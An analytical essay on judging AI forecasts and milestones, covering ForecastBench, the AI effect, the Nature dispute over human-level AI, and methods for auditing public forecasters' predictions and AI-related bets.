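FRI's ForecastBench compares AI models' forecasts with those of superforecasters. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Superforecasters had been the more cautious group about AI in the 2022 tournament. Later in 2026, FRI announced that several models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters".

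Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024, and the AI models have since answered different questions. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less certain as the two sets of questions grow further apart. The superforecasters, who normally work in teams and revise often, also worked mostly alone in the exercise and rarely updated their answers. The company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

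These are good reasons to doubt that AI has caught up with superforecasters at their best, but it may have caught up with a superforecaster who works alone, which is still a high standard.

Good Judgment also argues that models may copy forecasts from prediction markets. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from these markets, and when FRI showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Copying a good market is a sensible way to get a good score, but it shows little about the model's own judgement.

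The company's evidence for its own forecasters is less convincing. It describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, and says that its superforecasters beat both the AI and the market in September 2025. They put the probability of a rate cut at 100% when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but on one question the difference between 100% and 92% changes the Brier score by less than 0.01. If there had been no cut, the superforecasters' log score would have been infinitely bad.

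Some superforecasters had raised the same objections before the models caught up. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes one who noted that FRI tests several AI systems every two weeks, so sooner or later one will beat the target by chance. Others said that an early win would depend heavily on questions about weather, sport and financial data, where AI has easy access to the numbers. FRI has promised a new round with superforecasters, which would answer the complaint about old scores, but it won't affect the forecast of 2028 because the panel was asked about the 2024 score.

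## What people say after a milestone is reached

Before any model had caught up with them on ForecastBench, some superforecasters explained why they would distrust an AI win there. Other objections come only after a machine has done what a critic said it would not do, when it is hard to tell whether the critic has a good reason or is making an excuse.

### Five replies

Critics tend to give one of five replies when a machine reaches a milestone they doubted. Proponents give much the same replies when a deadline passes without the predicted result or a model does badly.

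| Reply | From a critic | From a proponent |
|---|---|---|
| The result isn't what it looks like | Brooks: Waymo's taxis only appear to be driverless | Amodei: AI already wrote 90% of the code inside Anthropic |
| The test measured the wrong thing | Hofstadter in 1996: chess doesn't require thought after all | OpenAI: the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted its model's reasoning |
| The method decides who was right | Marcus: coding tools work because they add symbols, as he had advised | McCarthy: chess programs advanced by brute force, not the intelligence he had bet on |
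| Only the date was wrong | Barnett: his timelines were too long | Hinton: he was wrong about the timing but not the direction |
| Another test is what counts | Chollet: two successors to the original ARC puzzles | Musk: a later deadline, with the goal reworded |

Some of these replies were correct. OpenAI's score nearly tripled when it changed the settings it had complained about, and Barnett had been too pessimistic, and he paid. So readers can't tell from the wording of a reply whether someone is making excuses.

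Critics and proponents both say of missed forecasts that only the date was wrong. Critics say this after the event, so anyone can measure the error, while proponents say it before the event has happened and can go on saying it indefinitely.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard similar replies from people who forecast politics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported on 284 experts whose predictions he had collected over about two decades. When events went against them, they defended themselves in seven ways:

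- the conditions they had attached to the forecast never came about;
- a shock from outside upset everything;
- the predicted outcome very nearly happened;
- it hasn't happened yet, but it will;
- politics is too chaotic for one forecast to count;
- it was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse;
- unlikely things sometimes happen.

Any of these defences can be true. Christiano could fairly have used the last one after the olympiad medal, since events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Tetlock's evidence against the experts was that those whose forecasts had failed used the defences much more than those whose forecasts had come true, although a forecast can also succeed by luck.

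He also measured how much each expert should have changed their mind. He asked them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was. The ratio of those two probabilities determines how much the outcome should shift their confidence, just as Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts meant that a gold medal should shift the odds between their views by a factor of two. Experts who turned out to be wrong changed their minds much less than they should have by their own estimates, especially those who explained everything with one big idea.

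### The AI effect

The AI effect is older than most of the milestones people now argue about. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described it in *Machines Who Think* (1979), writing that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler had already said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

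Tesler's remark became famous through Hofstadter, who called it Tesler's theorem in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* but worded it as a claim about AI instead of intelligence. The wording matters slightly, because people can stop calling a working route planner "AI" without deciding that planning a route never took intelligence. The same book contains Hofstadter's guess about chess. Seventeen years later he decided that chess didn't require thought, which is an example of what the theorem describes.

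A crowd can show the AI effect even if nobody in it changes their standards. Suppose a hundred critics each name a different thing that AI won't do, machines do ten of those things every year, and each refuted critic concedes and stops objecting. After five years, fifty critics are left, all pointing to things machines still can't do. A newspaper reader who remembers the earlier objections will think the critics have changed their standards five times, though none of them has. Something like this happened when two of the researchers who proposed the Winograd schemas conceded and other people went on proposing new tests. Showing that a particular critic moved the goalposts requires two statements from that critic, one from before the result and one from after.

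There is some experimental evidence that ordinary people adjust their views in the way Tesler described. In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants in total. They first sorted human attributes into "shared" ones, which people think AI has to some degree, such as using logic or language, and "distinctive" ones, which people think only humans have, such as having a personality or beliefs. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Monin works, participants rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

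For the main test, Santoro and Monin had about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctive attributes such as morality and relationships as more essential than those who had read about trees did. The tree article was a sensible control because it shows that reading about something impressive and non-human isn't enough to produce the difference.

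These participants had made no forecast, so they weren't defending a failed one. They were also rating what is essential to being human, which isn't the same as judging whether a machine is intelligent. And someone who has just read that machines can use language may reasonably look for whatever still separates people from machines. So the studies make it more believable that critics revise their standards without noticing, but they don't show that any particular critic has done so. Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will keep responding to AI this way or get used to it and stop.

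### When a late objection is right

Critics can also be right to object after a machine passes a test, because the test may have been flawed. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, had two faults that pushed scores in opposite directions. Each problem gives a model a real request to fix or change software, and hidden tests check the new code. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

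The faulty tests lowered models' scores, and the leaked problems raised them. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems. If a model could pass those only by luck or by remembering the answer, a model that solved all the others and none of those would score about 84% (418 ÷ 500). The forecasters who had expected 88% by the end of 2025 may therefore have overestimated the models by less than it seemed, or not at all. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the easiest way to pass a test that rejects correct answers is to have seen the answer it accepts. The 84% is only a rough ceiling, since a faulty test may still accept some correct solutions.

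The audit appeared long after models had begun to score well, and its criticisms were still sound. So timing matters, but it can't settle whether an objection is honest. Three questions together do better:

1. Did the critic state the reservation before the result?
2. Would the same standard disqualify people?
3. Does the objection lead to a new prediction that could turn out to be wrong?

A critic who states a reservation before a milestone is reached can't have invented it afterward to save face. Pinker's 2022 comments on GPT's blunders meet this standard. But people learn about a test by watching machines take it, and it would be silly to ignore a real flaw just because nobody noticed it beforehand.

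The question of whether people meet the same standard goes back to Turing, who answered Jefferson's demand for a heartfelt sonnet by pointing out that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either. The question also challenges critics who dismiss language models because they make things up, forget instructions or do worse when a problem is reworded. People do all of these things, so the critics have to show that models do them more often or in a different way. The question is less useful for milestones that were never about matching people, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic don't excuse a calculator's wrong answer.

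The last question comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He noticed that scientists rarely abandon a theory when an observation contradicts it. They keep its central claims and adjust something else, which he thought was often right. He called a research programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away each failure after it happens.

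Astronomers twice tried to reconcile Newton's theory with observations by proposing an unseen planet, and succeeded once. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as the theory required. Urbain Le Verrier suggested that another planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. People looked for Vulcan for decades, but it wasn't there, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were equally legitimate defences of Newton's theory, because astronomers could test each one by looking for the planet where he predicted it.

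By this standard, Davis's defence of Hofstadter's claim about chess does badly, because no chess result could count against it. Chollet does much better, since each new version of ARC amounts to a prediction that models will struggle with a particular kind of task, and at first they did. Musk makes another checkable forecast each time a deadline passes, but Lakatos also wanted some predictions to come true, so a programme that only did this would be degenerating too.

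### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues claimed in *Nature* that human-level AI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they concluded that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Two of the four are philosophers, one is a computer scientist and one is a linguist.

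They start by assuming that people have general intelligence. A standard that most people would fail therefore can't be a requirement, and a machine doesn't have to be better than people to qualify. Instead of relying on one decisive test, they collect increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, much as one does when judging another person. Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, lists three tiers:

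| Tier | Examples of the evidence | Do leading models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few people meet it |

*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* criticises sceptics who revise their hypothesis after every success so that it always predicts failure just beyond what machines can do. It calls this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", which is much like Lakatos's complaint about degenerating research programmes. The criticism would be fair to a person who kept revising their position in this way, but it is unfair to sceptics as a group if different people held the successive positions.

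Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one in Marcus's newsletter. They accuse the proponents, in turn, of moving the goalposts closer, saying that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and only later came to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, so this reservation was plainly stated long before ChatGPT. However, that definition treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, which is a matter of degree. It doesn't specify how broad the range must be before a system counts as general, so both sides can cite it in support.

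They also argue that benchmarks are easy to game, because developers train models on the tests or on close imitations of them. The SWE-bench audit supports this, as do medical studies they cite, in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that gets the right diagnosis without the information a doctor would need has probably found a shortcut. Their example of a gamed Turing test, the 2014 chatbot Eugene Goostman, is weaker, because there were much better experiments by 2026.

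Their economic evidence is weaker still. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, so it can't show what today's models can do. They also cite evidence that only a minority of firms report worthwhile returns from AI. That evidence is about deployment, and firms can be slow to benefit for reasons unrelated to a model's intelligence, such as regulation or the cost of reorganising work.

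Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do it with new photographs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't mean that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything outside that task. They're right, but we know a pigeon is limited because it fails at so many other things. If a difference in a machine's inner workings never affected what it did, no test could reveal that difference, and the objection would be like Jefferson's about the sonnet.

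They do give one example of the difference. People and language models judged the reliability of various news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the prompt included a warning about the uncertainty.

This is the best argument in the reply. It doesn't disqualify people, who did better than the models on the same task. It also leads to the prediction that models will fall behind people on tests that reward knowing when not to answer. They did fall behind on the second version of RadLE, the radiology test that took points away for confident mistakes. If models catch up on such tests, Quattrociocchi and colleagues should drop the argument.

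Chen and colleagues' claim is also hard to check, but for a different reason. Their tiers sort existing evidence, so it isn't obvious what could happen in the next few years to show that they were wrong. The Brundage bet at least commits Marcus to a prediction that can be checked. Much of the dispute is about how to use the word "general", and readers won't learn much from either definition about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

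### Two people who changed their minds

Someone who believes that only a thinking being could do a certain task, and then sees a machine do it, can consistently conclude either that the task doesn't need thought or that the machine thinks. Hofstadter drew the first conclusion about chess in 1996. In 2023, he moved a long way towards the second about conversation.

Doug Hofstadter told Kim in a podcast interview, *Doug Hofstadter*, that he had expected AI to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Then came Deep Blue, the Go programs, better translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. He described the experience as "very traumatic" because some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

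In the 1960s Douglas Hofstadter wrote a program that produced random grammatical sentences. He asked himself why his own sentences meant something and the program's didn't, and decided that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. He set out this idea in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In 2023, more than forty years later, he applied the same standard to chatbots and concluded that their words often do track things, so they have meaning. He then argued that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He admitted that this was "a slippery slope", and many people would not accept every step.

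Hofstadter's theory of the self depends on loops, in which a system represents and acts on itself, and he was astonished that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Readers of the interview pointed out that a language model does have a kind of loop, because it reads each word it has written before it chooses the next. Hofstadter could have argued that the models worked because they contained the loop he had always said was necessary. That would have been the "my method" reply from the table, and it might have been partly true, but he instead put his astonishment down to his own naivety.

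He kept some of his objections. The Decoder (2023) quotes his warning that it is a "deep mistake" to treat systems that have experienced only text as reliable authorities on the world outside it, and that this mistake will undermine society's idea of truth if it becomes common. That view is compatible with any opinion about how fast AI is improving.

Hofstadter was still frightened two years later. In an interview with Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he recalled writing an essay in about 1993 called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our artificial successors would count as "us". After a few years he changed the date in the title to 2093, and now he was wondering about 2033. He gave no time frame as a forecast, so his new view is as hard to score as his old one. He had told Kim that part of him said five years, part of him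 said twenty, and part of him had no idea.

The economist Bryan Caplan's change of mind is easier to follow because he had bet on his earlier view. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett $500 that AI wouldn't be getting As by 2029. His *AI Bet!* gives the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

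Caplan's main argument was that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold. One reader replied that this rule, like any forecast of no change, is wrong about every technology that does change things.

GPT-4 came out in March and scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, where an A starts at 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years, and that "Base rates have clearly failed me." Barnett also gave GPT-4 the exam and tried to grade as fussily as Caplan. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he too awarded an A, but he wasn't yet sure that the model could win him the bet.

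Caplan first thought that GPT-4 might have been trained on his blog post, which included the answers, but friends assured him that it hadn't. If GPT-4 had only memorised the old exam, it should do much worse on a new one, so he tested it on a midterm from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas and said that he now believed.

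Caplan hadn't conceded the bet in March. He still gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck, and inflation was making the eventual payment cheaper. His estimate is reasonable if an AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam, because it would then get at least five A's out of six about 89% of the time (0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1), leaving him about an 11% chance. That same month, Barnett conceded his own bet without waiting for the deadline. Caplan was less gracious than Barnett but just as honest, since he made his estimate public.

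### How often do people concede?

No published study appears to have counted how often AI's critics concede after a milestone, or how often its proponents do after a missed deadline. Tetlock's October 2025 CV lists a related paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which he wrote with Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and others. It is about the separate question of whether people who disagree over the dangers of AI change each other's minds.

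The known concessions are a poor guide to how often people concede. Many come from people who had made a bet and so had an opponent who would ask for the money. Even then, one of Levy's four opponents never paid. Someone who told a reporter in 2015 that computers would never write a decent essay is under no such pressure and can simply stop mentioning it. Measuring how often people concede would require collecting predictions before the results were known, going back to every forecaster afterwards, and deciding how to count those who said nothing.

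## How to score a public forecaster

To score Gary Marcus or Elon Musk, an auditor has to compile all their predictions from years of posts, talks and interviews, and can easily be unfair at every step without meaning to.

### Collecting the claims

An audit should cover all of a forecaster's claims or a random sample of them, not just the memorable ones. Ed Zitron, who writes about the technology industry, is one of the most widely cited critics of AI. In 2026 a Reddit user posted a list of his failed predictions on a forum for people who want AI to advance faster. To check whether the list was biased, the programmer Dan Luu asked ChatGPT for Zitron's predictions without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He concluded in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that the Reddit user hadn't picked especially bad examples, and that Zitron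 had made many other failed predictions.

Using ChatGPT to find predictions is better than working from memory, but it may be more likely to find those that people have already quoted and mocked. A fixed rule, such as checking every post from a given year, would avoid that. For *Futurist predictions*, a 2022 audit, Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He read whole books and generally stopped only when an author began repeating himself. He says this stopping rule would have ended the Zitron audit after a few predictions.

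Repetition can also distort the score when an auditor collects every claim. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, which davegoldblatt published in March 2026, lists 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts in Marcus's newsletter. One of its two grading methods used 164 themes. If those themes cover the whole collection, each contains about 13.5 claims on average. Someone who writes fourteen times that language models still make things up has made one prediction, and counting it fourteen times mostly measures how often he returns to the subject.

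### Fixing the date and the wording

The auditor should copy each claim word for word, with its date and enough of the surrounding text to show what it meant. According to the Reddit list, Zitron predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise a lot more money, so Zitron was right, although the prediction wasn't bold.

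Luu took one prediction to be about GPT-5 until a reader pointed out that it was probably about GPT-4.5. He reread the post, agreed, and added that the wording was unclear. Forecasters should therefore get a chance to check an auditor's list of their predictions before anyone scores it.

Changing a single word in a forecast can reverse its grade. The researcher Stuart Armstrong organised an audit of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, and *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* includes the instructions to graders. In their example, a prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" counts as false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" counts as true or weakly true.

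Many claims have no date. A forecast that AI companies will crash someday, for example, can't fail. After some of his dated predictions had failed, Zitron wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu noticed fewer dated predictions from then on.

Zitron's defenders often say that he is early, not wrong. If he gave a date, the audit can record how early he was, as it can for McCarthy's bet on chess, which was about eleven years early. But being early can't excuse a false statement about the past. A market crash in 2027 wouldn't make it true that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", as Zitron wrote in December 2024, or that models were basically the same as a year before, as he wrote in January 2026.

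Other defenders deny that the forecaster ever said language models couldn't improve, which a dated quotation can settle. Some complain that the auditor refuted some of his points and ignored others. That complaint is often correct, and the best way to answer it is to list all of his points.

### Claims that say too little

Some claims can't be scored yet, or ever. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted AI predictions into types, give the example of a conditional one: if we build a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment. Nobody can score this until someone builds such an AI. Another type is a statement about the whole field, such as that AI is impossible without a new understanding of knowledge. An auditor should set these claims aside and report how many there were, because 20 correct predictions out of 25 mean something different if the forecaster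 also made 400 claims that nobody could check.

Claims that could hardly fail are harder to deal with. Luu left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse or raise money, because a company that expects to lose money has few other options. Leaving out such claims also makes mathematical sense, because easy predictions can hide bad ones in an average score. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 99% chance and none of them happens. The average Brier score is 0.98, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the forecaster adds forty predictions at 99.99% and they all come true, the average falls to 0.20, about what Metaculus's users scored on their yes-or-no questions about AI.

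But Luu already knew how these claims had turned out when he dropped them. An auditor who dislikes a forecaster will be tempted to call the correct predictions trivial. It would be safer to decide which claims are trivial from their wording alone, before looking up any results.

Writing out the opposite of each claim, as Oliver Habryka did with Marcus's 2024 list, can help prevent a vague claim from being scored as correct merely because something like it happened. Habryka took the opposite of "modest lasting corporate adoption" to be that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history.

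Writing out the opposite of a claim shows how much the forecaster committed to. The opposite of "OpenAI will collapse or raise money" is that it will do neither, which almost nobody expected. Sam Altman said "we may see" AI agents join the workforce. The opposite is that we may not, and a person could have accepted both statements. If no sensible person would have bet on the opposite, or if both versions can be true, the forecaster shouldn't get any credit for the claim.

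The auditor has to choose the opposite, though, and the choice can decide the grade. Marcus predicted seven to ten models at GPT-4's level. Habryka took the opposite to be "fewer than seven or more than ten", which made Marcus wrong because there were more than ten. Marcus thought he deserved credit because people had been surprised that he expected so many. If the opposite had been "hardly anyone will catch up with GPT-4", he would have been right. A supporter and an opponent of the forecaster could agree on the opposites before anyone grades the claims.

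### Who should do the grading

Kurzweil's admirers often cite an accuracy rate of 86% for his predictions. Luu went through the same predictions and put the rate at 7%.

The gap may be partly due to strictness, since a strict grader wants every part of a prediction to be right and a lenient one gives credit if most of it is, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. If each part independently has an 86% chance of being right, a prediction needs about 18 parts before the chance that they are all right falls to 7% (0.86¹⁸ ≈ 0.07). Kurzweil's predictions are detailed but probably don't have that many parts, so the graders must also disagree about what he meant or what happened.

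Outside graders may be too hard on a forecaster who writes unclearly, and the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests two reasons. An uncharitable reader will judge a vague prediction false even if a charitable one would judge it true. Readers who misunderstand a prediction also end up grading a more or less random statement about the future, which will usually be false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found Kurzweil's predictions difficult to score.

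Armstrong's audit used 34 volunteer graders instead of a single grader. He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, which the volunteers graded on a five-point scale. According to Slashdot, they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide on 10%. These predictions did considerably worse than Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, so the result can't be compared directly with the 86%.

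The rules required volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true. This is sensible because graders who judge truth and difficulty together will mix them up, but somebody then has to measure difficulty separately. The rule that volunteers work down the list from the top was less sensible. Ten of the 34 didn't finish, so the statements near the end probably got fewer grades. In the earlier audit of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, which *Assessing Kurzweil* describes, each of the nine volunteers got the 172 statements in a different random order.

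Claude and ChatGPT scored the dataset of Marcus's claims, with no human graders. By their scoring, he was right more often than wrong on the claims they could check, and did best when he was specific and technical. In an online discussion copied on frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that having "an LLM scoring claims about LLMs" was circular, and invited readers to check anything that looked wrong.

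He also pointed out that the two models' grades matched on the claims they graded with the most confidence. That is weak evidence that the grades are right, since both models were probably trained on much of the same text and could make the same mistakes. ChatGPT's grades relied on documents from AI companies, which aren't neutral about Marcus's complaints. Claude's grades had no published table of evidence.

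One reader in the discussion said the dataset counted Marcus's warnings of a crash as wrong, and another asked whether he had ever said when the crash would come. If he hadn't, those warnings were still open in March 2026. A person could estimate the machines' error rate in grading to within about ten percentage points by checking 100 of the 2,218 claims at random.

Self-grading has the opposite problem, because forecasters know exactly what they meant but want to have been right. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. It gives a reason for each grade and leaves the original wording unchanged, so readers can dispute a grade. The table compares the five sets of grades.

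| Predictions | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's, in the 86% claim | Kurzweil | 86% correct |
| The same predictions | Luu | 7% correct |
| Kurzweil's for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% true or weakly true |
| Marcus's claims, 2022 to 2026 | Claude and ChatGPT | More right than wrong |
| State of AI Report, 2018 to 2025 | Its own authors | 33 hits, 13 partial hits, 23 misses |

The report's predictions score 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. The report advises readers to be suspicious of partial hits, which had a large effect on its latest results. Of the ten predictions it made in 2025, it counted two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses, so half points raise that year's score from 20% to 45%. In earlier years, only about one prediction in seven was a partial hit.

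One of the five was about opposition to data centres in the United States. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* gives that prediction only partial credit because, although the opposition became a campaign issue, the prediction also included an effect on the 2026 election results. A strict grader would call that a miss. An outside grader might also have noticed that the report's breakdown by topic adds up to 57 predictions, although its authors had graded 59 by then.

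### What a threshold tests

Bets are easier to score than other forecasts, because the two sides have already agreed on the wording and the deadline. But the threshold they choose may not test the belief that led them to bet.

Remmelt and Marcus bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. (This Marcus is a market trader, not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt wins $25,000 if at least two of three things happen, and otherwise loses $5,000:

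- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion;
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million;
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the deadline.

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That revenue would have to fall by 92% to reach the threshold. A year earlier, it was about $51 billion, six times the threshold.

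These criteria test whether customers stop paying for AI. But Remmelt thought a crash was most likely to come from investors, and that subscription revenue might mostly hold up. Early in November 2026, Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that markets had lost $2.5 trillion in a day and that the AI bubble "may finally have popped". Even if he is right, a fall in share prices doesn't count towards the bet. Remmelt will almost certainly lose the bet, though he may have been right about investors.

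He gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and the trader gave him about 4%. If there is no crash by these criteria, the odds in favour of the trader's estimate over his rise by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.96 ÷ 0.75), so his loss should change few minds.

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Freddie deBoer offered a much broader bet in February 2026. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* gives his stake as $5,000 and quotes his claim that AI will not "meaningfully disrupt the economy" in three years. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer explaining that he chose economic statistics because they are more or less objective, while terms like AGI let people change the criteria. DeBoer was tired of predictions about what AI would do and wanted people to show him what it was doing already. He also argued that "tomorrow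 will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption, which is the no-change forecast.

DeBoer wins only if all 17 of his conditions hold on 14 February 2029. zeshen lists them in full. The next table shows five, with the chances traders gave in the Manifold market *Will the US economy still be normal*.

| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Real GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
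| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers falls by no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Labour productivity grows by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| No single official category of occupation loses half its jobs | 71% |

Most of these limits are extremely generous to deBoer. Another of the conditions limits unemployment to 18%, so the rate could roughly quadruple to 17% and still satisfy it. Productivity could grow by 5% a year, more than twice its usual rate, and be only 16% higher after three years. Most people would say AI had meaningfully disrupted such an economy, but deBoer could still collect his money.

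DeBoer could also lose for a reason that has little to do with the argument. zeshen would take his side on every condition except the one about occupations, because some official categories are so small that one could easily lose half its jobs. Since deBoer needs every condition to hold, his overall chance can't be higher than the 71% for the occupation condition. If the five conditions in the table were independent, the chance that they all held would be only 34%. They aren't independent, because an economic upheaval would break several at once, but a long list of conditions is still less likely to hold than each condition alone would suggest.

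There is little evidence of how Alexander replied. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) says that he balked and suggested ten years instead of three. But the same summary wrongly places the 15% unemployment of the 2020 pandemic in the 2008 financial crisis, so its account of his reply needs confirming. A ten-year bet would also need new limits, because ordinary productivity growth of 2% a year comes to about 22% over ten years, which would exceed deBoer's 20% limit even without AI.

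Narrower bets are easier to interpret. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* describes a bet on US unemployment. Readers discussed a threshold of 8%, less than half of deBoer's. One reader thought AI would not push unemployment even that high by 2027, because people who lost their jobs could find others in a growing economy.

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others made another narrow bet, against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. Measuring from the peak keeps a recovery from counting as explosive growth. If output per person fell by 12% and then rose by 15%, it would be only about 1% above its earlier peak.

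MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if it has a 20% chance of winning. The bet tests one forecast of extreme growth, and its result won't settle whether AI has changed the economy. If Moll and Ho win, growth could still have reached 10% a year, several times the normal rate.

### Comparing the record with simple forecasts

Once the grades are in, the auditor should compare them with the no-change forecast and with a trend forecast, which extends recent growth.

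Zitron's remarks about Meta show why an auditor needs to compare predictions with both a no-change forecast and a trend forecast. In a November 2024 talk, he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu gives Meta's revenue as $135 billion in 2023 and $165 billion in 2024, a rise of 22%. At the end of 2024, the no-change forecast for 2025 was $165 billion and the trend forecast was $201 billion. Actual revenue was $201 billion. Zitron gave no number, but a dying company's revenue should have fallen below both forecasts. Someone who had predicted $190 billion would have comfortably beaten the no-change forecast but done worse than the trend forecast.

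The State of AI Report says that predicting nothing unusual would score well on its questions, but it doesn't report how well. Its grades allow a rough estimate. If all 69 of its predictions were that something new would happen, a no-change forecast would have been right about the 36 that did not come fully true. That is a score of 52%, compared with 48% for the report's predictions.

Their forecasts may still have been useful, because a hit on an unlikely event deserves more credit than a correct guess that it won't happen. If well-informed people had given each of the 69 events a 20% chance, they would have expected about 14 to happen, and 33 hits would be remarkable. If they had given each a 50% chance, 33 hits would be slightly fewer than expected.

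The auditor therefore has to estimate how difficult each prediction was, using evidence from before the result, such as a market price or a survey. By that standard, Marcus deserves more credit for doubting that GPT-5 would come out in 2024, which traders in one market had thought likely, than for predicting that models would still make things up. The auditor can then group the hits by the chance others had given each event, for example below 20%, between 20% and 80%, and above 80%. If no estimate from the time exists, people who don't know the outcome can supply one, although they will be hard to find for famous cases.

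### Two forecasters with the same hit rate

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten yes-or-no questions about whether AI will reach a milestone within a year. Each gives an 80% chance to the answer they favour, and each is right seven times. Both therefore have a Brier score of (7 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.22.

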